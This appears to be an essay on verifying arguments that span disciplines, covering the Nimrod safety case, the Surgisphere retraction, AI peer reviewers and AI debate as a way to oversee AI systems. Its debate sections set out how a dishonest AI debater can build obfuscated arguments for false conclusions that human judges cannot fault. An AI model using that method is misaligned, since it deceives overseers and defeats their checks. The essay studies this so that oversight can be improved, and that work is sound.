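Douglas (2018), in *Resisting the great endarkenment*, puts more of the burden on the experts. Outsiders can easily judge some experts by their results, such as whether a chess master wins matches or a dentist stops a toothache. It is harder to judge experts such as climate scientists, epidemiologists, ecologists and toxicologists, because their advice may take years to prove right or wrong and many other causes affect the outcome. Douglas thinks these experts must be able to explain their judgements to people outside the field. They should be able to say why they hold a view and, if pressed, why they reject the alternatives, though they need not present all their evidence. Universities give little credit for this work, and she would like them to reward it.

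Millgram suspects this demand comes from philosophy, where explaining oneself to outsiders is a mark of seriousness. He once took a painter to lunch in Manhattan because the man's pictures showed a witty, informed grasp of philosophical questions. The painter could hardly say anything about them. Millgram later thought it had been unfair to ask, since the painter thought in images and was fully competent at his work.

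Douglas requires explanations only from experts whose advice other people act on, so the painter is a poor counterexample. Millgram has a better objection, based on his experience with students who could not tell which of their own criticisms were serious. If those students are typical, explanations will not enable outsiders to certify an argument. But Douglas mainly wants explanations to help outsiders recognise a real expert, which is easier. Even that is not straightforward, because some frauds explain themselves very well, and she suggests watching how people respond to criticism and new evidence.

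Explanations can also expose a bad step between fields, even if the listener judges neither expert. If the toxicologist had explained the threshold to the council in plain words, she or he would probably have said that only the dissolved form counts. A councillor who remembered that the chemist had measured the total could then have asked about the difference. This works only if the same person hears both explanations, and an editor who collects written approvals from six specialists may never hear any.

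### Two specialisms in one head

Someone who knows both fields seems well suited to check the steps between them, but may not be able to connect the two. Lumsden and Ulatowski, in *Casting Light Upon the Great Endarkenment*, argue that Millgram pays too little attention to people with several specialisms, but they warn that the specialisms may stay unconnected even in one person. They imagine two physicists who play golf. One uses physics to estimate how wind and humidity will affect a shot. The other has to shut out the physics while playing and think in the coach's terms, and cannot translate between the two. Lumsden and Ulatowski suspect that the second kind may be quite common, though they offer no evidence beyond this example.

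If they are right, a chemist with a second degree in toxicology might read the first half of the water report as a chemist and the second half as a toxicologist, and approve both. It would be safer to choose someone who has used chemists' measurements to decide whether water was harmful, even if that person has only one degree.

Douglas also describes a less demanding kind of double training, *interactional expertise*. Someone who has it knows a field's language well enough to talk with its experts but cannot do research in the field. She suspects that many philosophers of science have it. But even this takes a lot of work to acquire, and each new problem may require a different combination of fields.

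Outsiders may not know which fields a problem needs. Lumsden and Ulatowski ask who could say whether Auckland's Sky Tower would survive a magnitude 8.5 earthquake, and admit that they do not know whether to call a geophysicist, a structural engineer or a geologist. Somebody has to make that choice before any specialist can start.

### How engineers write the steps down

Engineers put the steps between specialisms in writing. An *interface control document* lists what has to match where two parts of a system meet, such as the size of a bolt, the voltage of a power supply or the units in a data file. The teams on both sides agree to it, and neither may change it alone. This is very close to what Nguyen recommends. But the Mars Climate Orbiter's teams had a correct specification of this kind and never compared the software with it, so a project needs someone to check the work against the document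 as well as someone to write it.

An interface control document covers one boundary at a time. To show that a whole system is safe, engineers in several industries write a *safety case*. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) gives the usual definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

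*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to set out a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that an aircraft's control system is acceptably safe. Evidence includes things like test results. An argument here is the rule that leads to the larger claim from the evidence, or from smaller claims about components and operating conditions. The safety case's author therefore has to write down the step that the town hall took without noticing. A reviewer who examined every claim, piece of evidence and rule would be carrying out an end-to-end check.

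### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Several organisations had approved the aircraft's safety case.

The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and published the result as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to changes made in three different decades. In about 1969, the manufacturer fitted a duct that became extremely hot. The manufacturer's successor added more hot ducting in about 1979 and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. The review concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited when it reached the duct.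 BAE Systems, the company now responsible for the design, responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

According to the review, the danger came from how the fuel system and the hot ducts fitted together. A safety case should reveal this kind of problem. Three organisations worked on this safety case between 2001 and 2005.

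| Organisation | Its task | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| BAE Systems | Carry out the first two phases of the work | Left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many |
| The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team | Manage the project and carry out the third phase | Gave the management to a fairly junior person, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and signed off the work |
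| QinetiQ, a defence technology company | Act as independent adviser | Signed off the work without having read any of the reports |

The list included the fatal hazard, H73, a fire involving the hot duct, but BAE had left it open and unclassified. The Ministry's team later had to decide what to do about the remaining risks, and it wrongly classified H73 as "Tolerable".

Three approvals are normally good evidence that a report is sound if everyone who signed has read it. QinetiQ had not, so it was just as likely to approve a bad report as a good one, and its signature should not have made anyone more confident. The review found that BAE had misled the other two organisations at the handover meetings, and that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

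In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), the investigator, Haddon-Cave, recalls that no one who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. These were the people who knew most about how the aircraft behaved. The safety case was formally approved during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

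This failure was in one way simpler than the one in the water case. All three organisations had the authority to look at the whole argument, and the dangerous combination had its own line in the records. A reader with no engineering knowledge could have discovered that the work was unfinished by counting the open hazards. Adding a fourth organisation's signature would not have helped if that organisation had behaved like the other three.

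Haddon-Cave found the same habits elsewhere. Auditors tended to check whether a company had followed the procedure for producing a safety case, and seldom asked whether the case was any good. Some diagrams of safety arguments were yards long, and their complexity reassured people who had not followed them. He also cites the safety researcher Tim Kelly's point that writing a safety case and challenging one require different skills, and that the second is often missing. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, draws a parallel with a butcher whose mistakes caused a food poisoning outbreak. His safety plan described meat cooling at a physically impossible speed, and the inspectors did not notice.

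Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", so that their writers would look for dangers rather than start by assuming safety. He wanted them short and easy to understand. The regulator would own a single case for each type of aircraft, and front-line crews and maintainers would have a major role in writing it. He also wanted meetings to include a "Mr Awkward" who asks unwelcome questions. On the American funding panels, people treated doubting an expert as breaking the rules, so a Mr Awkward would need someone senior to tell the others that asking such questions was his job.

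Haddon-Cave's advice also shows that a buyer who accepts a sealed result must still know enough to ask what is missing from it. The Ministry bought its safety case from the manufacturer much as a hospital might order a blood test, and the review says that the Ministry "outsourced its thinking". Haddon-Cave does not object to all outsourcing, but he insists that the buyer remain an "intelligent customer".

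### Papers with thousands of authors

In science, readers usually expect a paper's authors to answer for it. That is difficult when there are very many authors. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson, a fundamental particle, had 5,154. *From Lone Genius to Wisdom of the Crowd* (2019), an article from the American Institute of Physics, asks how far all of them should be accountable for a mistake by one or a few. Habgood-Coote says in *What's the Point of Authors?* that many of the 5,154 had not read the paper and that a significant number had died before it appeared.

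The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg think size alone is not the problem. They cite, for example, Gaspard de Prony, a Frenchman who organised the calculation of enormous mathematical tables. He hired unemployed hairdressers, among others, to do the arithmetic, which he had reduced to addition and subtraction. They did most of the labour, but de Prony controlled the method throughout and could defend or correct the results, so the philosophers consider him in effect the only author.

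They contrast this with *radically collaborative* research, in which specialists at many institutions each control their own part and nobody has a view of the whole. Their examples are particle physics, climate modelling and multi-site medical trials. Nobody is in de Prony's position, and they conclude that no individual or group can claim to be the author.

Habgood-Coote thinks they are half right, because authorship combines several jobs that different people could do. One job is to receive credit, and everyone who contributed can share that. Another is to assert only what one knows, and he lists four ways in which a group might meet this requirement:

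- every member knows every claim;
- at least one member knows each claim;
- one member knows all the claims;
- the group knows the claims collectively, as Hardwig thought a community might.

A panel that checks an argument piece by piece relies on the second option. The water report seems to satisfy it, since the chemist knows one number and the toxicologist knows the other. But the report fails once someone adds "when the total is 12, at least 10 is dissolved" to the list of claims, because no panel member knows that. The second option is therefore reliable only if the list includes every claim the argument needs.

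Drummond Rennie and two colleagues proposed in 1997 that papers should have *contributors*, who did the work, and *guarantors*, who take responsibility for the integrity of the whole. Some medical journals now name a guarantor alongside the authors. Habgood-Coote would drop the role of author and add two others, a writer and a spokesperson who deals with criticism after publication. His own paper lists about 40 contributors, but he is its only writer, spokesperson and guarantor.

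His guarantor promises that every claim in the paper is true. In radically collaborative research, perhaps no one can honestly make that promise. He suggests that such a paper could have no guarantor, that its researchers could do more work until one of them was able to serve as guarantor, or that a group could serve instead. Having no guarantor would at least tell readers that nobody vouches for the whole paper, though it may sound like an admission of failure.

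### The Surgisphere retraction

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) requires authors to meet four conditions. They must contribute substantially to the research, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and, since 2013, agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. This accountability means ensuring that someone properly investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part.

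Habgood-Coote notes that if a team divides the work so completely that one person collects the data and another does all the writing, nobody meets every condition for authorship, so the paper has no authors.

A scandal in 2020 showed that the fourth condition does little before publication. In May, *The Lancet* published a study of about 96,000 hospital patients with Covid-19. The study reported that patients who received the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine were more likely to die, and the World Health Organization suspended part of a drug trial within days. The data came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose chief executive was one of the paper's four authors.

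Outside readers soon noticed oddities, such as the study attributing more deaths to Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded by that date. The other three authors asked for an independent review of the data, but Surgisphere refused to hand over the full dataset, citing its agreements with clients. The three retracted the paper 13 days after it appeared because they could no longer vouch for the data.

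The three authors eventually met the fourth condition. When questions arose, they tried to have them investigated, and when that proved impossible, they withdrew the paper. But they had put their names to a study without checking that its data were real. This kind of accountability depends on somebody raising a question, and in this case strangers raised it after publication.

*The Lancet* changed its rules that September. More than one author must now have directly accessed and verified the data, and the paper has to name them. If a university team works with a company, at least one of the named people must come from the university. The editors also promised to find at least one reviewer who knows the kind of dataset involved, and a data scientist when the dataset is very large. Like the IPCC's new rules on sources after the glacier error, these changes mainly help ensure that the data and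 sources used in an argument are sound, so they would not have helped the town council, whose data were fine.

A journal that asks which authors verified the data could also ask which of them checked each step from one field to another, and print their names. Two people would have to sign for each step, one from each field, just as teams building two connecting systems both sign an interface control document.

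### Can people answer for what they cannot check?

Whether someone without expertise can answer for a report that spans several fields depends on what they promise. Suppose a town clerk who knows no science has to answer for a water report. The clerk cannot honestly say that the measurement is right, but can promise that a competent person has checked it, that the chemist and the toxicologist have both confirmed how their numbers fit together, and that someone will look into any later complaint. If nobody has confirmed how the numbers fit together, the clerk can refuse to sign.

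The ICMJE's fourth condition requires a promise of the second kind, and Habgood-Coote's guarantor makes one of the first. Nguyen describes something in between. He once wrote a paper with an expert on game design because neither had time to learn the other's literature. He relied on his co-author's expertise but treated himself as responsible for the whole paper. It grew out of long conversations, which gave each of them many chances to ask what the other meant.

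The weakness in the clerk's promise is that someone who knows neither field may not notice a step that needs checking, especially when the same word appears on both sides of it. The clerk therefore needs help listing the steps, and giving that help is probably the best use for Millgram's philosophers or anyone else who is good at taking arguments apart. They would only have to find each step and pass it to people who can judge whether it is sound.

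Stricter penalties would not give authors the knowledge to check each other's work. Holding every author responsible for every claim gives them all a reason to check the whole paper, as Habgood-Coote says, but an author who cannot judge a colleague's part can only trust the colleague or refuse to sign. Penalties work much better on people who could have checked and did not bother, such as those who signed for the Nimrod.

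### When the author is an AI system

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has said since 2023 that AI systems should not be authors, because they cannot take responsibility for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It requires authors to disclose their use of such systems and holds them responsible for everything they submit. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals in all fields, took the same position that year.

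If journals divided authorship as Habgood-Coote proposes, an AI system could perhaps be a contributor. He doubts that credit belongs only to humans, and mentions a paper that lists several bonobos among its authors. The guarantor would still have to be a person or an organisation, because readers need someone to hold to account if the paper is wrong.

That person may be in a worse position than the town clerk. When people write a cross-field argument together, normally at least one of them understands each part, so a guarantor who receives a complaint about the toxicology knows whom to ask. If an AI system drafted all the parts, there may be nobody to ask about any of them. The guarantor could ask the system, but it may have changed since then. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications run on models that other companies maintain and can change without notice. To keep the promise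 that the ICMJE requires, the guarantor would have to find specialists after publication, and it would be better to find them before.

Lee and colleagues also suggest how outsiders could do part of the checking of safety cases for AI systems. Developers would build each case with software that links every claim to its evidence. Government bodies or accredited companies would then use a second tool to check whether the case was complete and consistent and whether its evidence was authentic. A public or shared registry would keep the approved versions. Such checks would have exposed the Nimrod's open hazards at once. They would be less likely to catch the mistake in the water report, which left a claim off its list but had good evidence for every claim on it.

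The software could also encourage people to approve work they have not read. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which would guard against this by questioning the people responsible. QinetiQ's signatories would have failed such an audit because they had not opened the reports. But audits take time, and one person who took responsibility for a batch as large as OpenAI's 722 mathematics papers could promise little more than to handle complaints.

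## Can AI systems check what specialists miss?

No guarantor can read 722 papers properly, but an AI system could read all of them and the papers they cite. It could also compare what two fields mean by the same word, which specialists on a panel may be too polite to do. An AI system could review an argument and list the faults it finds, or two systems could debate the argument while a person judges the points they dispute.

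### How good are AI reviewers?

Some journals publish their reviewers' reports, so researchers can compare them with AI reviews of the same manuscripts. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, did this for 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They used up to three human reports on each paper and had three AI models review the version that the human reviewers had seen. The models could open the supplementary files and the authors' code, and could search the web except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the human reports. Each model could make up to five criticisms.

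The team split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms. Then 45 scientists, working on papers in their own subfields, spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
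| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of what they wrote was useful. Only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically significant. The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models, because the human reviewers averaged nearly nine each and had room for minor points. Under the same limit, later versions of all three models scored lower on an automated test that the team built from the study.

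### Most criticisms come from one reviewer

Kim and colleagues also compared every criticism in each review with every criticism in the other reviews of the same paper. Two criticisms counted as a match if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper. An AI model, GPT-5.4, did the matching, and the team corrected the results for its error rate on a sample labelled by people.

| Reviews compared | Pairs of criticisms that matched |
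|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% |
| A human and an AI | 5.1% |
| Two AIs | 20.9% |

The first figure understates how much human reviewers agree. Two reviews with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs. If the reviews share two criticisms, only 2.5% of the pairs match, even though 22% of each reviewer's criticisms also appear in the other review. In the study, 25.8% of one human reviewer's criticisms also appeared in another human's report, and 27.1% appeared in an AI reviewer's, so the AI was about as likely as a second human to make a given criticism.

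Reviewers' criticisms overlap little, so a group of reviewers raises many different problems, but most criticisms come from only one person. If each of two colleagues has an independent 25.8% chance of repeating a criticism, there is a 55% chance that neither does. With different reviewers, the authors might never have heard about that problem.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much reviewers miss. If every problem in a paper is equally easy to find and reviewers search independently, the share of one reviewer's findings that another repeats equals the share of all problems that a single reviewer finds. That share is about 26%, so three reviewers together would miss 41% of the problems.

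Neither assumption is quite right. Some problems are more obvious than others, so reviewers overlap on the obvious ones and the estimate understates how many obscure ones they all miss. Editors also pick reviewers for different parts of a paper, which lowers the overlap, so each reviewer may find far more than 26% of the problems in their own part. This doesn't help catch problems at the seams between disciplines, which are in no reviewer's part.

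An AI reviewer can fill some of these gaps. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no match in any human report, and the scientists judged 81.8% of those to be correct. The figure was similar, 84.4%, for AI criticisms that a human had also made, though the scientists rated fewer of the AI-only ones as highly significant. Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel should therefore reveal real problems that the panel missed, but somebody will have to identify the nearly one in five new criticisms that are wrong.

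### Would an AI reviewer notice a bad seam?

Kim and colleagues do not report how often reviewers criticised a step from one field to another. But they sorted the scientists' comments on the AI reviews into types of strength and weakness, and several of these are relevant to the question.

Of 132 comments on strengths, 45 praised the models' attention to statistics and method, such as noticing when authors had wrongly treated their data as independent. Meadow made a similar mistake at Sally Clark's trial. Another 28 comments praised the models for reading the authors' code. One scientist admitted that he or she doesn't do this regularly because it takes so long. Checking the Mars Climate Orbiter's software against its specification would have been the same kind of work.

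Another 27 comments praised the models' technical depth, such as noticing that a word in one subfield carries a commitment the authors had not met. Fifteen praised the models for catching mismatches between sections of a paper, the category closest to the error in the water report.

In 54 of the 260 comments on weaknesses, scientists said that a model lacked knowledge of normal practice in a field, which was the most common complaint. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not giving enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert replied that CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keeps such details internal and that nobody expects authors to publish them. In 37 comments, scientists said that a model had wrongly called something missing. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised an air pollution study for not correcting a known bias, although the authors had described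 their correction and given its equation.

Both weaknesses could matter where an argument moves from one field to another. A reviewer who does not know what specialists in each field take for granted will struggle to tell a gap in the argument from a convention, and one who loses track of a long document may forget the condition attached to the first field's result.

### Mistakes that AI reviewers share

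The AI models in this study often produced the same criticisms, so using several of them may make a check less reliable than expected. At the 20.9% match rate, two AI reviews with four criticisms each would have about three matches among their 16 pairs of criticisms. The limit of five criticisms exaggerates the contrast with humans, because reviewers who can name only a few problems are likely to name the same obvious ones.

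Reviewers who find the same things may also miss the same things, and the study's figures suggest that these models did. On average, one AI reviewer made 36.3% of the human criticisms that had passed all three tests. Three of them together would have made about 74% if they had missed things independently, but they made 59.2%. Some of this gap would appear with any reviewers, since some problems are hard for everyone, but whatever the cause, the paper's authors receive fewer of these criticisms.

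Even a modest shared blind spot cancels most of the benefit of extra checkers. Suppose each AI model misses 30% of faulty steps. If the misses are independent, three models will all miss the same fault only 2.7% of the time. But if 20% of faults are of a kind that no model can detect, at least 20% will escape no matter how many models check.

The "hypothesis hivemind" experiment in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how similar different models' ideas are. The researchers gave 12 models from four companies the full text of 102 papers, half from materials science and half from biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each paper. Each model answered ten times. The researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured their similarity, with 1 as the maximum.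 For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. For biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76.

They also estimated how many distinct ideas each set of ten hypotheses contained. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. For biology, the number rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

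Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because all the hypotheses had to extend the same paper. Models that have similar ideas also don't necessarily make the same mistakes. But a reviewer usually has to think of a possible problem before looking for it, so models that think of the same possibilities will probably miss the same problems.

AI agents could also divide the evidence among themselves, as a panel does, but it is unclear whether they would combine it better than the students in hidden-profile experiments did. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The study used panels of three to seven judges who had all read the same debate. Neither discussion nor voting significantly improved the AI panels' accuracy, and larger panels did no better.

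In panels of similar judges, members of a correct minority gave up the right answer more often than members of a mistaken minority switched to it. The pattern reversed when the judges were diverse. None of these judges held facts that the others lacked, but an agent that alone knows the decisive fact would start in the same position as the correct minority.

An agent also has to act on the facts it has. Ríos-García and colleagues, cited by Bisht and colleagues, evaluated more than 25,000 runs by AI agents in eight scientific domains. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26% of cases.

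### Two AI systems and a human judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check. Two equally capable systems take opposite sides of a question, and a person judges which has won. Each debater can attack the weakest point in the other's case, then the weakest point in the reply, until they are disputing something the judge can settle without having to follow the whole argument.

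*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One AI system has written a large change to a program, and another claims that one function in it returns a wrong value. The first defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, which uses a library of existing code. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one installed. A judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the program.

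AI debaters can save a judge a lot of work by narrowing an argument to a single disputed step. If they split an argument with 1,024 steps in half, then keep splitting the disputed half, they reach a single step in ten rounds. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that if both debaters argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle problems far too large to check directly.

In the water case, one debater would argue that the water is harmful, and the other would reply that the chemist measured the total concentration while the threshold is for the dissolved form. If the first debater denied this, the judge could check the chemist's notes to see whether anyone had filtered the sample. Raising this question on a panel might offend a colleague, but the second debater has an incentive to raise it because doing so wins the debate.

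### A long argument with one false step

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a serious problem they found in experiments where people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument for a false answer in which nearly every step was true. Both debaters knew the argument contained a mistake, but neither could find it. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

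Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that the number is not prime, but finding the two primes is extremely hard. Suppose a dishonest debater says it is prime, splits the possible factors (the numbers from 2 up to the square root of RSA-2048) into two ranges, and claims that neither contains a factor. One of the claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which one without knowing roughly where the smaller prime lies. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 ranges, and 1,023 of the claims about them are true.

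The honest debater can only say that one of the claims must be wrong. But the proof that the standard test is reliable also has many steps, and the dishonest debater can say the same about it. A judge who checks a few steps at random will probably find nothing wrong with either argument.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool anyone, because a search for factors looks so different from a proof. Their physics questions produced more convincing cases, in which they saw no easy way to find the mistake without going through every claim. Honest arguments were also long. Two of them already contained about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

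They also gave a recipe for building such arguments. To defend a false conclusion F, the debater picks a claim A that has a 50% chance of being true, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second assertion is false. If A is false, the first is false, while the second counts as true in formal logic. So exactly one of the two is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each assertion in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and still exactly one is false.

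A panel would struggle to reject such an argument because each assertion is about 99.9% likely to be true, even though the argument as a whole is certainly unsound. Kyburg's lottery has the same structure, since each ticket is almost certain to lose but one must win.

### Making the other side state its doubts

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduces a general audience to a form of debate meant to solve this problem by giving the two AI systems different jobs. The prover defends an answer, and the estimator only says how likely each claim is to be true.

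1. The prover gives its answer and splits the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for each of these claims.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it says is wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
4. The two systems repeat the process with that claim, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

In each round, the prover gains points if the estimator's new probabilities conflict with its earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other direction. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the new probabilities. Later rounds count for more, and whatever one system gains, the other loses.

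The estimator does not have to find the mistake in the prover's argument. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, one of them false, and neither system knows which one. The estimator can give each of the ten a 90% chance of being true and still reject the original claim. To score well, the prover has to pick a claim where the 90% estimate is far off. But it will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is only ten points too low. If it then splits that claim in the same way, the next estimate will be off by at most one point. A prover that cannot find the flaw in its own argument therefore gains almost nothing.

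Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can secure a certain minimum score if it knows whether each claim it makes is true and its argument meets a condition called stability. They also proved that if the prover sometimes gives wrong answers, an estimator with comparable computing power can push its average score below that minimum. Training the two systems until neither can do better should therefore produce a prover that gives the right answer almost every time. The result concerns averages over many questions, so it does not guarantee that any particular argument is sound.

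"Comparable" is also generous, because the proof's limit on the estimator's computing needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in each split. That factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover has to split its argument into very few claims at a time.

The original 2025 proof defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who joined the project found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

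### Would it reject good arguments?

An argument is stable if small chances of error in its claims cannot add up to a large chance of error in its conclusion. More exactly, if each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. The smaller ρ is, the more stable the argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether most studies support a drug when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. The same definition gives the other two values in this table.

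| What the conclusion needs | ρ | Worst case if each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three true claims | 1 | 5% |
| A majority of studies, when two thirds are favourable | 4 | 20% |
| All of nine true claims | 9 | 45% |

The last row is the nine-step argument discussed earlier, with the same limit of 45%.

Beth Barnes objected that the 2025 version's definition seemed to exclude every argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition allows such chains if people set ρ high enough. But training the systems then takes roughly as many debates as the argument has individual steps, so people would save little work over checking every step. If they set ρ lower, the method will reject a long chain even when it is sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the method cannot distinguish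 sound arguments of this kind from unsound ones, and they think it safer to reject both.

This limitation is serious for cross-field arguments because many of them are chains, like Millgram's example of reactor shielding. An author can make a chain more stable by finding several independent pieces of evidence for each step, and Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable version exists whenever there is enough such evidence. But they also ask whether a human judge could tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. The sources for the claim that the Himalayan glaciers would melt by 2035 looked independent, but they all traced back to one man.

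Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future methods could require AI systems to prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate only the rest. This would suit an argument that combines mathematics with experiments, though the debate would still have to cover whether the theorem applies to what the experimenters measured.

### Debates in front of people who are not experts

Most experiments have tested simpler kinds of debate. Carro and colleagues recruited 507 people for five experiments on scientific and technical subjects few of them were likely to know, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

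Reading the debate raised accuracy from 41.3% (38 of 92 people) to 57.6% (53 of 92). Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, which was the wrong one in half the cases (51.3% before and 48.8% after). A second AI system arguing the other side therefore seems to help, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. With only 92 people, the true accuracy after a debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%. The best result, 65.3%, came from groups that combined their judgements in a weighted vote.

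Carro and colleagues also asked some people a related question that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but the increase was not statistically significant.

A persuasive adviser can do harm. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which AI judges agreed more often with stronger AI advisers and became less accurate as a result. Someone who asks one highly capable system whether a cross-field argument is sound may face the same risk.

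Results with AI judges are mixed. In one of Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate worked better than a single adviser only when the judge was capable enough. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a procedure in which the two AI systems resolve their disagreements step by step instead of competing. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' accuracy by 6.3% on average but lowered the accuracy of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. Laypeople may therefore need a different procedure from specialists.

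In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people read a whole short debate and then chose an answer. They did not follow a long argument down to a single step, so the results provide little evidence about whether lay judges could do that reliably.

### Can debate turn a seam into a question for a lay judge?

Debate relies on somebody splitting the argument correctly. The smallest claims must be simple enough for the judge to check, and the claims at each level must together settle the claim above them. The second requirement concerns how the specialists' claims fit together. For example, the town hall's argument splits into "the concentration is 12" and "the compound is harmful at 10". Each claim is true as its specialist meant it, but together they do not settle whether the water is harmful.

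The proofs for prover-estimator debate assume that this requirement is met, with a fixed rule that works out the correct answer to each claim from the correct answers to the smaller ones. If the rule is "compare the two numbers", an honest estimator that knows the water is safe gives the main claim a low probability, but it also has to give both smaller claims high probabilities. The rule then makes its estimates look inconsistent, and the prover gets the points.

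Barnes and Christiano's earlier version handles this better. They noticed that a debater could mislead the judge using only correct claims, so they added a question to each round about which answer the claims support. The opponent can then choose to debate the step from the claims to the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano also dealt with ambiguous words. When an AI debater makes a statement, the organisers save a copy of the debater, and the opponent can later ask that copy what a word meant, such as whether it referred to "total" or "dissolved". The copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot choose whichever answer has become more convenient.

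This earlier version does not solve the obfuscated arguments problem, while the newer one leaves out the exchange of arguments and counterarguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope someone will combine the strengths of different methods. For now, an estimator can give a low probability to a claim that may contain an error where disciplines meet, but it cannot explain why.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on prover-estimator debate and found that the prover's smaller claims often drifted away from the ones they were meant to support. The models had at most eight billion parameters and barely learned the task, so the result is little evidence of what current systems could do. It does show that systems have to learn to split a claim correctly, although the theory assumes a correct split.

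A lay judge could probably settle a question that spans disciplines if the answer depends on one recorded fact, as in the water case. If nobody has established the fact, as with the target cells in the TGN1412 case, a debate can only show that it is missing, though that would still be very useful.

Other links between disciplines depend on experience that specialists cannot easily put into words. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they could not write out an argument for it that a layperson could check. An experienced toxicologist may sense that a threshold will not apply to a particular town's water, but still lose the debate because they cannot explain why.

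### Why trust a checker that nobody can check?

If people cannot check an argument, they may not be able to check an AI system's verdict on it. They could ask a second AI system to check the first, but they would need a reason to trust the second. Hardwig's point about experts also applies to AI systems, since a reason to trust the checker is evidence about the checker and not about the argument.

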